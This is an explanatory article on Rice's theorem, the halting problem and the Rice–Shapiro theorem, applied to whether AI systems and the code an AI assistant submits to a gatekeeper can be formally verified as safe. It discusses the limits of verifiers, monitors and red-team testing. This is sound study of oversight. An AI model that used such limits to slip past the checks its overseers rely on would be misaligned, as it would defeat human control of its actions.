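# Rice's theorem and what undecidability does and does not rule out for AI verification

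## Halting, decidability and what a verifier does

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is a result in computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what algorithms can compute. Roughly, it states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A trained AI system is a program, so the theorem has come up in arguments about AI safety. Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that a general method for controlling intelligent machines would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Fox (2024) disagreed in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, arguing that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether one can determine that a machine is, say, contained or moral. Judging such a dispute requires a few ideas,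 most of them from the 1930s.

### Programs, functions and the universal machine

A program is a finite text. A computer that follows the text on some input may eventually stop with an output, or it may run forever. The program below looks for a whole-number square root:

```
root(n):
    k = 0
    while k * k != n:
        k = k + 1
    return k
```

On input 9 the program stops and returns 3. On input 10 it tries 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on forever, because no whole number squared is 10. So the program computes a function that has a value only at the perfect squares 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. This is a *partial computable function*, meaning the input-output behaviour of a program, which may be undefined on inputs where the program never halts. Infinitely many program texts compute each such function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* entry gives a simple reason: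 adding steps to a program that add a number and then subtract it again leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

Proving anything about all programs requires an exact model of a program. The standard one, the *Turing machine*, comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. It has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding a symbol. At each step the machine scans one square. It then follows a finite table of rules that gives, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* entry describes a machine that adds. The machine represents a number n by n + 1 ones, so 3 + 4 starts as four 1s, a 0 and five 1s. It erases the first 1, replaces the 0 with a 1 and erases one more 1. The eight 1s that remain represent 7.

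The model deliberately sets no limit on time or tape, so if a Turing machine cannot do a task, no real computer can do it either. However, a verification question that is undecidable for programs with unlimited memory may be decidable for devices of a fixed size, which will matter for neural networks. To conclude that no algorithm can do a task, we also need the *Church–Turing thesis* that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure a person could carry out by following fixed rules. Nobody can prove the thesis, because "procedure" is an informal notion, but the rival definitions of the 1930s all turned out to be equivalent to Turing's. Fox also defends a physical version, on which no physical process, including a quantum computer, can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. If that is right, making a verifier more intelligent may make it much faster but will not remove these limits.

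Programs can also be inputs to other programs, as they are for compilers and virus scanners. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, wrote each machine's table of rules as a string of letters and then replaced the letters with digits, so that every machine became a whole number. The machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end became 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. Turing then described a *universal machine*, a single machine that starts with the coded table of any other machine on its tape and carries out that machine's steps. A laptop that runs whatever software its owner installs is an everyday example. Because a program can be written as a number or a text, it can even take its own text as input.

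### Decidable, semi-decidable, reduction

A yes-or-no question with infinitely many instances is *decidable* if one algorithm, which always stops, answers every instance correctly. "Is n prime?" is decidable because an algorithm can try every smaller number above 1 as a divisor. Decidability is a property of the whole family of instances, and any single instance is trivially decidable. For example, if the question is whether one particular program stops on one particular input, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

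A question is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm outputs yes in finite time whenever the answer is yes, though it may run forever when the answer is no. The *halting problem* is the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. It is semi-decidable, since an algorithm can run the program and output yes if it stops. Until then, this method gives no answer. A checker can detect some endless runs, because a machine that returns to exactly the same state, tape and position will repeat the same steps forever. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, locate the difficulty in the runs that neither stop nor repeat. The call `root(10)` is one of those, because k is larger on every pass.

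The logician Emil Post showed in 1944 that a question is decidable exactly when both it and its negation are semi-decidable. If one procedure confirms every yes answer and another confirms every no, alternating between them one step at a time decides the question, because one of them must eventually finish.

A *reduction* is a computable translation of one problem into another, so that solving the second would solve the first. For example, the halting problem reduces to the problem of whether a program ever prints the symbol #. Any program p can be altered by renaming any # it already uses and making it print # immediately before it stops. The altered program prints # exactly when p halts, so an algorithm for the printing problem would yield one for the halting problem. If no algorithm can solve the halting problem, none can solve the printing problem either. The translation must run from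 the problem already known to be impossible to the new one, a direction people often reverse. The reduction does not make halting and printing the same property. *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) illustrates the difference with tiny programs, including one that prints 0 and then idles forever and another that does nothing, and so halts without printing.

### Why no algorithm decides halting

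An algorithm for the halting problem could also settle hard mathematical questions. Paulson (2022), in *On Turing machines*, gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A program that tries every combination in turn and stops at the first solution halts if and only if the theorem is false. A halting algorithm would therefore have settled in one call a question that occupied mathematicians for more than three centuries. This is a reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists, but the proof that it doesn't is a separate, short argument by contradiction.

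Suppose that somebody has written a program `halts(p, x)` which always stops, returning "yes" if program p stops on input x and "no" if it does not. Then the following is a program as well:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) == "yes":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

Given the text of a program p, `contrary` checks whether p would stop when run on its own text, then does the opposite. We can then run `contrary` on its own text.

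1. The first line calls `halts(contrary, contrary)`. By assumption this call returns either "yes" or "no".
2. If it returns "yes", `contrary` goes into the endless loop. It does not stop, so "yes" was wrong.
3. If it returns "no", `contrary` stops at once, so "no" was wrong.

Both answers are wrong, and the only assumption was that `halts` exists, so `halts` does not exist. The name *diagonal argument* comes from a table with every program down the side and the same programs, as inputs, along the top. Each cell records whether the row's program stops on the column's input. `contrary` differs from every row at the cell where that row meets its own column, so it cannot be any of the rows, although the table was supposed to list every program.

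For any halting checker that someone builds, the argument also produces a specific program on which that checker fails. The checker may return "yes" for a program that runs forever, return "no" for one that stops, or run forever itself. In the last case, `contrary` never gets past its first line, so the right answer would have been "no". A different checker may handle this program correctly, but it fails on its own version of `contrary`. Because halting is semi-decidable but not decidable, Post's result implies that non-halting is not even semi-decidable, meaning that no algorithm can confirm every case in which a program runs forever.

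Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper, which is nearly right. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in it. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a real number. He called a machine circle-free if it prints infinitely many digits, proved that no machine can determine which machines are circle-free, and derived from this that no machine can determine whether a given machine ever prints 0. He was trying to settle the Entscheidungsproblem, David Hilbert's question whether a general procedure can tell which formulas of first-order logic are provable. The halting problem in its modern form, with the self-referential proof, appears in a 1952 textbook by Stephen Kleene, and Martin Davis named it in a 1958 book. Lucas reaches the same conclusion and also gives some credit to Alonzo Church, who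 required a calculation to finish in order to count as one. Paulson mentions a 1965 letter in which the computer scientist Christopher Strachey recalled Turing describing a proof for the halting problem itself. Because the printing problem and the halting problem translate so directly into each other, Hamkins and Nenu accept that Turing "essentially proved" the theorem, and 1936 is a fair date for it.

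### A trained AI system as a program

A system built on a language model has three layers. The innermost is the *weights*, a long list of numbers, often many billions, that are set during training and then stay fixed. The next layer is the code for a *forward pass*, which is one evaluation of the network on one input. The input is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The code combines the tokens with the weights through a set sequence of multiplications, additions and other simple operations to produce a probability for each possible next token. The number of steps is known beforehand for an input of a given length.

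The outermost layer is the *agent loop*, ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, feeding back its outputs and the results of tools such as a web search or a command line:

```
agent(task):
    history = task
    repeat:
        output = model(weights, history)
        if output == "finished":
            return history
        result = run_tool(output)
        history = history + output + result
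```

Here `model` stands for the forward passes that produce one complete output, one token at a time. Nothing in the loop guarantees that the model will ever output "finished". The halting problem arises at this layer because the loop can run without limit.

Together, the three layers form one finite text, and are therefore a program in exactly the sense above. This description still fits when a model picks its next token at random, as language models usually do, or when tools return results from the outside world, if we count the random numbers and tool results as further inputs. Fox similarly idealises an intelligent machine as a device that acts on the world only through its program's output.

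### Testing, verifying and three demands on a verifier

To test such a system is to run it on some inputs and look at what it does. One bad output is conclusive evidence that the system can misbehave. A run of good outputs is much weaker evidence, because the inputs left out are so numerous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, and no test suite makes a dent in that. (Where the possible inputs are few, testing can be conclusive. If a function takes a single byte, 256 tests cover everything.)

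Verifying a property means proving that it holds on every input it covers, including inputs nobody has tried. The proof needs a *specification*, a formal statement of the property. "The agent never issues a command that deletes a file outside its working folder" can be turned into a specification with some effort, but "the agent is harmless" can't be until somebody spells out what counts as harm. Fox calls this kind of certainty "a tremendously high bar" because it requires a mathematical proof that starts from descriptions of the system and of what people want from it.

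A *verifier* is an algorithm that attempts such proofs. It takes a program and either passes it as having the property in question or rejects it. Ideally, it would be *sound*, passing only programs that have the property, and *complete*, passing every program that has it. It would also always stop. A *general verifier* meets all three conditions for every program. An unsound verifier may certify a dangerous system. An incomplete one raises *false alarms*, rejecting systems that have the property and leaving their builders to redesign them or look for another proof. One that does not always stop may leave its users waiting without knowing whether it will ever give an answer.

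For halting, the diagonal argument rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and certain to stop on every program, but any two of these demands are easy to meet. A verifier that passes every program is complete and always stops, though it is worthless. One that runs the program and passes it if it finishes is sound and complete but may never return. One that passes only programs with no loops and no calls to themselves is sound, always stops and passes infinitely many programs, but it raises a false alarm about every program whose loops do end. For the opposite property, running forever, no verifier can be both sound and complete, even with unlimited time, because no algorithm can confirm every program that runs forever without also passing some that halt. The following sections discuss which of the three demands has to be dropped, and when, for other properties and for the programs that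 people actually build.

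## Rice's theorem: statement, proof and conditions

People who want to verify an AI system usually want to know more than whether it halts, such as whether it ever reveals a password or whether its answers are correct. Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to all such questions whose answers depend only on the function that the program computes. Rice proved it in his 1951 doctoral dissertation at Syracuse University and published it in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953).

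### The statement

Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write φₑ for the partial computable function that program number e computes. Two programs m and n compute the same function, φₘ = φₙ, if on every input they either both halt with the same output or both run forever. A property of programs then amounts to a set P of numbers, namely the numbers of all programs that have the property. The theorem needs two definitions, which Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, state in this form:

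- P is *semantic*, or extensional, if any two programs that compute the same function are either both in P or both outside it.
- P is *non-trivial* if at least one program is in P and at least one is not.

Logicians call a set that meets the first definition an *index set*. Rice's theorem states that every non-trivial index set is undecidable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some of these index sets: the programs that halt on every input, those that output 0 on every input, and those that halt on only finitely many inputs. The programs that add two numbers correctly form another. No algorithm decides any of them. The only decidable index sets are the empty set and the set of all programs, and a verifier can decide each of those by always giving the same answer, without reading the program.

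Rice's original version was about sets of numbers. A program run on all possible inputs produces a set of outputs, and Rice proved that no algorithm can tell from the program whether this set has a given non-trivial property. The modern version also covers properties that depend on which input leads to which output. Rice stated the result in strong terms, as the absence of any general method for getting information about the set from the program, but he also gave its main qualification: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

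### The proof by reduction

Suppose that P is a non-trivial semantic property and that a function `has_P(program)` always stops and correctly returns "yes" or "no". The proof uses this function to decide halting.

Consider the nowhere-defined function, which a program computes if it runs forever on every input. Assume for now that this function lacks P. Because P is non-trivial, some program a has it. Now take any machine M and any input x, and write this program:

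```
N(y):
    run M on x, ignoring its output
    return a(y)
```

M, x and a are all part of N's text. N's own input is y, which plays no part in the first line.

1. If M halts on x, then N gets past the first line and does what a does, for every y. N therefore computes the same function as a. Since a has P and P is semantic, N has P.
2. If M runs forever on x, then N never reaches the second line, whatever y is. N computes the nowhere-defined function, so N lacks P.

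N has P exactly when M halts on x, so `has_P(N)` decides the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, and therefore `has_P` does not exist.

This procedure doesn't get stuck when M runs forever, because it never runs N. It only writes N, by pasting three texts into a template, and gives that text to `has_P`. Stephen Kleene's *s-m-n theorem* guarantees that an algorithm can always do the pasting.

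In the remaining case, the nowhere-defined function has P. It therefore lacks the opposite property, "does not have P", which is also semantic and non-trivial. By the argument above, no algorithm decides the opposite property. Swapping the answers of an algorithm that decides P would give an algorithm that decides the opposite property, so no algorithm decides P either.

The proof yields slightly more than the theorem. For a fixed program a, every N either computes a's function or never produces an output, so no verifier can decide the property even if every program it receives is guaranteed to be one of these two kinds.

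For a complicated property, it might be hard to know which of the two cases applies. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) avoids the split into cases by running the supposed verifier on two programs instead of one. Suppose program a has P and program b lacks it. For any polynomial equation with integer coefficients, we can write two programs that both search for a solution in whole numbers. If they find one, the first goes on to behave as a and the second as b, so the verifier must return "yes" for the first and "no" for the second. If the equation has no solution, both programs search forever on every input. They then compute the same function, so the verifier must return the same answer for both, and it does not matter which. Comparing the two answers would therefore reveal whether the equation has a solution. Deciding this for every such equation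 is Hilbert's tenth problem, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm solves it.

Brossard also checked the proof in Rocq, a proof assistant that verifies each step of a formal argument. The same trick works if both programs run M on x instead of searching for a solution. The new argument avoids self-reference by using Hilbert's problem, but it relies on a result that was derived from the halting problem, so it still depends indirectly on the diagonal argument.

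### A second proof, by self-reference

Rice's theorem also has a direct proof that does not assume anything about halting. It uses Kleene's *recursion theorem* of 1938, which states that for any computable way of transforming programs, some program computes the same function as its own transformed version. In practice this means that a programmer may write a program that refers to its own complete text. With a and b as before, and `has_P` as the supposed verifier, such a program is:

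```
opposite(y):
    if has_P(opposite) == "yes":
        return b(y)
    else:
        return a(y)
```

The verifier is wrong about `opposite` whichever answer it gives. If it answers "yes", `opposite` computes the same function as b and so lacks P. If it answers "no", `opposite` computes the same function as a and so has P.

In *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions*, Carneiro (2018) checked this proof in Lean, another proof assistant, where it takes only a few lines given the recursion theorem. Carneiro then derived the undecidability of halting from Rice's theorem, reversing the order of the first proof. "Halts on input 0" is a semantic property that the constant function 0 has and the nowhere-defined function lacks, so it is undecidable.

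The two proofs produce different kinds of hard cases. Like `contrary` in the halting proof, `opposite` is built to defeat one particular verifier. N is an ordinary-looking program that does a long calculation and then some other job, and it can be written without knowing anything about the verifier.

### A safety example: the forbidden string

Let B be a string that a system must never output, for instance a private encryption key, and let the property be "never outputs B on any input". It is semantic, since it depends only on the outputs of the function. It is also non-trivial, because a program that always outputs "ok" has it and a program that always outputs B does not. Rice's theorem therefore applies, but the reduction is easy to carry out directly:

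```
W(y):
    run M on x, ignoring its output
    return B
```

If M halts on x, W outputs B on every input. If M runs forever on x, W never outputs anything. W is therefore safe exactly when M runs forever on x. Anyone with a general verifier for this property could decide halting by running the verifier on W and reading "safe" as "runs forever" and "unsafe" as "halts".

The words "ignoring its output" are needed because M might print B during its own run, which would make W unsafe for the wrong reason. W has to simulate M without outputting what M prints.

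This is an instance of the second case of the proof, because a program that does nothing is safe. Safety is still undecidable even if we exclude such programs by requiring a program to answer every input and never answer with B. The nowhere-defined function lacks this stricter property, so the first case of the proof applies, taking a to be a program that always outputs "ok".

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies the same construction to an AI assistant that writes small programs and submits them to a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper must decide from the code whether each program may run, and the forbidden action is opening a safe. One example, similar to the search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, looks for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program opens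 the safe if it finds an exception, so it is safe exactly if the conjecture is true. It never opened the safe in test runs of between ten and a million steps, but a gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture to certify the program on good grounds.

This program alone doesn't show that anything is undecidable. Proving undecidability requires the whole family of programs W, one for each M and x. Also, opening a safe is something a program does during its run, so the property is semantic only if we count such visible actions as part of what the program computes, as Pérez-Acle does.

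In both examples, the hard part is confirming safety, because running an unsafe program on the right input for long enough will show that it is unsafe.

### When the property is structural

Besides non-triviality, the theorem depends on four conditions: the property is semantic, the programs may run forever, the possible inputs are unlimited, and the class of programs contains the wrapper N. All four must hold for Rice's theorem to make a property of AI systems uncheckable.

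The property "halts on input 0 within 1,000 steps" is decidable, because an algorithm can run the program on input 0 for 1,000 steps and check whether it halts. Rice's theorem does not apply because the property is structural. A program that immediately outputs 0 has the property, while a program that counts to a million before outputting 0 does not, even though both compute the same function.

The proof fails at its first step. *N* behaves like *a* only after it finishes running *M*. If *M* takes 5,000 steps to halt, *N* is too slow to have the property, even though *a* has it. The verifier's answer about *N* therefore shows only whether *N* finishes within 1,000 steps, which does not solve the halting problem.

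*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses another structural property, having at most 100 internal states, as an example of what the theorem does not cover. The paper argues that the properties relevant to alignment are all semantic, because safety is about what a system does and not about its source code. This claim about alignment needs its own defence, since someone may want to know why a system behaves well as well as whether it does, and the reason is something other than its input-output function.

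A structural property can still be undecidable. Whether a program prints the symbol # during its run is a structural property, because two programs with the same final output may differ in it. The reduction from halting to printing shows that no algorithm can decide this property for every program. Rice's theorem does not determine whether a structural property is decidable, so each one needs its own argument.

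### When every program halts

Suppose that every program under consideration is certain to halt on every input. A programming language can ensure this by allowing only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. The functions that such programs compute are called *primitive recursive*. In this setting, the property "outputs 1 on input 0" is semantic and non-trivial but still decidable, because a verifier can run the program on 0 until it halts and check the output. The proof of Rice's theorem fails because N might run forever and so is not in the class.

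It would be natural to conclude that guaranteed halting solves the problem. For "never outputs B on any input" it does not, as this program shows:

```
D(y):
    simulate M on x for y steps
    if M has halted by then:
        return B
    else:
        return "ok"
```

D halts on every input, because it simulates M for only y steps. If M halts on x after 7,000 steps, D outputs "ok" on every input up to 6,999 and B on every input from 7,000 onwards. If M never halts on x, D outputs "ok" on every input. D is therefore safe exactly when M does not halt on x, so a verifier for this property would again decide the halting problem. The difficulty in verifying D comes from its infinitely many inputs rather than, as with W, from a run that might never end.

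Rice's 1953 paper ends with a general result of this kind. Given any program with at least one output, Rice constructs a program that always halts and has the same set of outputs. The new program reads its input as an input for the old program and a number of steps. It simulates the old program for that many steps and returns the result if there is one. Otherwise it returns a fixed output that the old program is known to produce. Non-trivial properties of the set of outputs are therefore undecidable even for programs that always halt, and Rice notes that the same holds for primitive recursive functions. The result covers "never outputs B" but not "outputs 1 on input 0", which depends on which input produces which output, so the latter can be decidable for programs that always halt without contradicting Rice.

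In *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, Hoyrup (2015) worked out exactly which semantic properties are decidable for a class of programs that all halt and that an algorithm can list, such as the primitive recursive programs or a standard list of polynomial-time ones. Some of these properties involve only finitely many inputs, like "outputs 1 on input 0", but others involve all inputs. If the programs in the class are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, one such property is that, for every n, some program numbered at most n gives the same outputs as the given program on the first n inputs.

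This imposes infinitely many conditions, but to check program 50, an algorithm needs to test only the values of n below 50. From n = 50 onwards, program 50 meets the condition because it agrees with itself. Hoyrup proves that all decidable properties of such a class can be built from these two kinds, with other growing bounds allowed in place of n. Guaranteed halting therefore makes some properties decidable, including a few that concern every input. However, the properties people want to verify mostly have the form "on every input, the output is acceptable", and D shows that these can still be undecidable.

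### When the inputs are finite in number as well

If every program halts and there are only finitely many possible inputs, the undecidability disappears. A verifier can run the program on each input, write the outputs in a table and apply any test that an algorithm can carry out. For a program whose input is two bytes, the table has 65,536 entries. The verifier can check whether B is among the outputs, or compare outputs to see, for example, whether changing one bit of the input ever changes the answer.

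If y can be at most 65,535, D is safe exactly when M does not halt on x within 65,535 steps. An algorithm can therefore decide whether D is safe by running M on x for that many steps.

Limiting a program to finitely many inputs does not make verification decidable unless the program is also guaranteed to halt. W ignores its input, so the proof that no general verifier exists still holds when only one input is possible.

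A time limit supplies both conditions. A program that must stop after T steps can read at most T symbols of its input, which leaves finitely many cases to try. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper who judges only the first T steps can decide every rule, though doing so may take a lot of computation. Any gatekeeper who is always right must take nearly T steps on some programs, which is about as long as running them. The proof uses another version of `opposite`, a program that runs the gatekeeper's procedure on its own text and then does the reverse of the verdict. If the procedure always finished early, the program would have time to do this within its T steps, and the verdict would be wrong.

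### When the class of programs is too poor

Finally, the proof requires the class of programs to contain N for every M and x, and some useful classes do not contain every such N.

A verifier can decide whether a simple controller with ten internal states, like the one in a lift or a vending machine, never outputs B. Such a controller reads its input one symbol at a time. At each symbol it outputs something and moves to its next state, according to a fixed table. "Never outputs B" is a non-trivial semantic property, and it covers infinitely many inputs because an input can have any length. To decide it, the verifier lists the initial state, adds every state that some input symbol leads to from a listed state, and repeats until no new states turn up. This ends quickly because there are only ten states. The controller is safe if no table entry for any listed state outputs B. Neither W nor D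 belongs to this class, because a ten-state controller cannot simulate an arbitrary machine.

Pérez-Acle gives two conditions for Rice's theorem to apply to a programming language. Programs in the language must be able to simulate any other program, with no fixed limit on time or memory. An algorithm must also be able to write a program that first runs a given simulation and then behaves like a chosen program. Any general-purpose language with an interpreter meets these conditions, if we ignore the limited memory of real computers. Dantsin and Wolpert give a more abstract criterion. Rice's theorem holds for any class of programs if algorithms can translate every program in the class into a Turing machine and every Turing machine into a program in the class.

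They use this criterion to prove a version of the theorem for recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence of inputs and carry information from one step to the next. According to their result, no algorithm can decide for every such network whether small input changes always lead to small output changes.

The theorem's implications for actual networks depend on how Dantsin and Wolpert define a network. Their network may run forever, has unlimited memory and stores exact fractions. Besides the usual multiplication of vectors by matrices, it has all the instructions of a simple general-purpose computer. The proof that these networks can imitate every Turing machine uses only those extra instructions, so the neural part contributes nothing to the undecidability. The theorem is correct for this class, but a trained network of fixed size is much more limited. Dantsin and Wolpert say that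 algorithms may still be able to test restricted classes of networks.

Rice's theorem also holds for some classes smaller than the set of all programs. *How Much Partiality Is Needed for a Theory of Computability?* (2023) proves it for a class in which every function is defined either on all inputs or only on an initial stretch of them. The theorem therefore needs some programs that fail to halt, but not every possible pattern of halting and not halting.

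The table below sets out what happens when each condition fails.

| Condition | An example without it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The property is non-trivial | "Computes some partial computable function" | Decidable, since the answer is always yes |
| The property is semantic | "Halts on input 0 within 1,000 steps" | Decidable by running 1,000 steps; other structural properties can be undecidable |
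| Programs may run forever | Programs that allow only loops of fixed length | "Outputs 1 on input 0" becomes decidable; "never outputs B on any input" stays undecidable because of D |
| The inputs are unlimited | Programs that always halt and take two bytes as input | Any test of the outputs that an algorithm can carry out is decidable by trying every input; without guaranteed halting, W still defeats the verifier |
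| The class contains the wrapper N | Controllers with ten internal states | "Never outputs B" is decidable by listing the states that the controller can enter |

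## Finding violations and confirming their absence: the Rice–Shapiro theorem

For some undecidable properties, an algorithm can confirm every yes answer or every no answer, but not both. For example, an algorithm can detect every program that outputs the forbidden string B, but no algorithm can identify every program that never outputs it. For other properties, such as halting on every input, no algorithm can confirm all the yes answers or all the no answers.

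### Searching every input at once

The obvious way to look for a violation is to run the program on input 0, then on input 1, and so on. This fails if the program runs forever on input 0, because the search never gets to input 1. The remedy is to interleave the runs:

```
find_violation(p):
    for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on without end:
        for each input y from 0 to n:
            run p on y for n steps
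            if p has output B by then:
                report y and stop
```

Suppose p runs forever on input 0 and outputs B on input 7 after 200 steps. Round 200 runs p for 200 steps on every input from 0 to 200, so the search reports input 7 by the end of that round. Restarting every run in each round wastes a lot of work, but the search cannot get stuck, because each round is finite. If p never outputs B, the search goes on forever, and nobody watching it can tell whether p is safe or will output B later.

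### The theorem

One input and its output are enough to show that a program outputs B. The *Rice–Shapiro theorem*, named after Rice and the logician Norman Shapiro, generalizes this to every semi-decidable semantic property, using finite tables of inputs and outputs such as "0 gives 5, 3 gives B". A function *extends* a table if it gives the listed outputs on the listed inputs, whatever it does elsewhere.

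By the Rice–Shapiro theorem, a semantic property P is semi-decidable if and only if some program can print a possibly endless list of finite input-output tables such that a function has P exactly when it extends at least one table on the list. For "outputs B on some input", the tables are "0 gives B", "1 gives B", "2 gives B" and so on. For "gives the same output on inputs 4 and 5", they are "4 gives 0, 5 gives 0", "4 gives 1, 5 gives 1" and so on.

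This is a strong claim, because the algorithm receives the whole program text and might have confirmed P by analyzing the code. According to the theorem, if an algorithm can confirm P for every program that has it, then so can an algorithm that only runs the programs and compares their outputs with a list.

Rice had most of this result in 1953, for properties of a program's set of outputs. He showed that every list of finite sets yields a semi-decidable property and conjectured that all semi-decidable properties arise in this way. The list has to give each set in full, including its size, because otherwise an algorithm that had matched three members could not determine whether to wait for a fourth. Rice (1956), in *On completely recursively enumerable classes and their key arrays*, met this requirement by coding each finite set as a single whole number. One such code adds 2ⁿ for each member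 n, so the set {0, 2, 3} becomes 1 + 4 + 8 = 13.

### Why the theorem holds

Turning a list into an algorithm is easy. The algorithm keeps printing more of the list while running the program on more inputs for more steps, and it accepts once the outputs match every entry in one of the listed tables.

For the other direction, suppose that `confirm_P(program)` returns yes in finite time exactly when the program has P. Then extending a function that has P never destroys P, and every function that has P has a finite part that also has P. If either claim were false, we could use `confirm_P` to confirm every case in which a machine M runs forever on an input x, which no algorithm can do.

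Suppose that extending could destroy P, so that f has P while some g that extends f lacks it. Then write this program:

```
U(y):
    alternate between two tasks and return the first output:
        compute f(y)
        run M on x, and if it halts, compute g(y)
```

If M runs forever on x, U's output can only come from f, so U computes f and has P. If M halts on x, U computes g, because f and g agree wherever f has a value, so U lacks P. So `confirm_P(U)` returns yes exactly when M runs forever on x.

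Now suppose that g has P but no finite part of g does:

```
V(y):
    run M on x for y steps
    if M has halted by then:
        loop forever
    else:
        return g(y)
```

If M runs forever on x, V computes g and has P. If M halts after 7,000 steps, V has outputs only on inputs below 7,000, so it computes a finite part of g and lacks P. Again, `confirm_P(V)` returns yes exactly when M runs forever.

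An algorithm can produce the list by writing every finite table as a program, running `confirm_P` on all of these programs in alternation, and printing each table that gets a yes. A function has P exactly when it extends one of the printed tables.

Rice's theorem follows from the Rice–Shapiro theorem. If P is decidable, then P and its negation are both semi-decidable. The nowhere-defined function has one of these two properties. Every function extends the nowhere-defined function, and semi-decidable properties carry over to extensions, so every function has the same property and P is trivial. Rice's own 1953 proof used the set of all whole numbers instead. He showed that this set has every non-trivial semi-decidable property of output sets, but it cannot have both a property and its negation.

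The proof needs programs that, like V, may run forever. The theorem can fail for programs that always halt. In 1958 Richard Friedberg found a property that an algorithm can confirm for every such program that has it, although no list of finite tables captures the property. Like Hoyrup's example, Friedberg's uses the program's own number. His result does not help us confirm "never outputs B", because confirming that the always-halting program D is safe would still confirm that M runs forever.

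### Three properties and their place in a hierarchy

"Outputs B on some input" is semi-decidable, as the interleaved search shows.

The property "never outputs B" is not semi-decidable. The nowhere-defined function has this property, and every function extends it. If the property were semi-decidable, then by the Rice–Shapiro theorem every computable function would have it, including the one that always outputs B.

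"Halts on every input" is not semi-decidable either, but for a different reason. A finite table gives outputs for only finitely many inputs, so no finite table has this property. The negation, "runs forever on some input", is not semi-decidable for the same reason as "never outputs B", because the nowhere-defined function has it and some extensions do not. For the same reasons, neither the stricter safety property from the previous section, answering every input and never with B, nor its negation is semi-decidable.

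The *arithmetical hierarchy* sorts properties by the pattern of "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀) needed to define them from something decidable. Here the decidable part is what a program p does on input y within t steps.

| Property | Definition | Level | What an algorithm can confirm in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs B on some input | ∃y ∃t: p outputs B on y within t steps | Σ₁ | Yes answers |
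| Never outputs B | ∀y ∀t: p does not output B on y within t steps | Π₁ | No answers |
| Halts on every input | ∀y ∃t: p halts on y within t steps | Π₂ | Neither |
| Runs forever on some input | ∃y ∀t: p does not halt on y within t steps | Σ₂ | Neither |

The letter is Σ if the definition starts with "there is" and Π if it starts with "for all". The number counts the blocks of quantifiers, where consecutive quantifiers of the same kind form one block because a single number can code the pair (y, t). Σ₁ is the class of semi-decidable properties, and Π₁ is the class of their negations. A definition only shows that a property is no higher than a certain level, since a simpler definition might exist. The Rice–Shapiro theorem rules out a simpler definition for "halts on every input" by showing that the property is in neither Σ₁ nor Π₁.

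Π₂ is much harder, even with a device that correctly answers every halting question. With such a device, we could decide "never outputs B" by asking one question, whether `find_violation(p)` ever stops. For "halts on every input", we would have to ask about input 0, input 1 and so on. We would eventually find an input on which p runs forever, if there is one, but no finite number of answers would confirm that there is none.

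The Π₁ pattern can also appear when every case is finite. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* invokes Trakhtenbrot's theorem to argue that no algorithm can certify safe behaviour over all finite hardware configurations. The theorem implies that no algorithm can confirm every statement of first-order logic that holds in all finite structures. A search through the structures in order of size finds a counterexample if one exists, but otherwise never ends, because there are infinitely many sizes. This limit applies to a guarantee for machines of every size, which a developer does not need in order to verify a particular machine.

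### Testing and red-teaming

Testing a program is a partial run of `find_violation`. *Red-teaming*, in which people or other programs look for inputs that make a system misbehave, is the same search, but it tries the more promising inputs first. If one prompt makes a model reveal a password, the claim that it never does so is false, and anyone can check this by running the prompt again with the same random numbers. Bug-finding tools rely on the same asymmetry between finding a violation and confirming that there are none.

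However many tests a program passes, another program gives the same answers on all of them but outputs B on some other input, so when inputs are unlimited, test results alone never confirm safety. They can support a statistical claim. If 1,000 prompts drawn at random all get acceptable answers, a tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of prompts drawn the same way would get a bad one. But attackers do not draw their prompts at random, so this figure is of little use for predicting what they will find.

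Testing cannot even refute the claim that a program halts on every input, because a run that has lasted an hour may stop a minute later. Testers therefore set a deadline. A single run longer than ten seconds refutes the claim that the program answers every input within ten seconds.

### Safety and liveness

The deadline changes the kind of property at issue. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give exact definitions of two kinds. Both are properties of executions, the sequences of states that a program goes through. A *safety property* holds if some bad thing never happens. An execution that violates it does so at a definite point, and no continuation can undo the violation. A *liveness property* holds if some good thing eventually happens, and no partial execution rules that out. "Never outputs B" is a safety property and "eventually halts" is a liveness property. Both terms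 are technical, so an assistant that never answers anything still satisfies the safety property "never outputs B".

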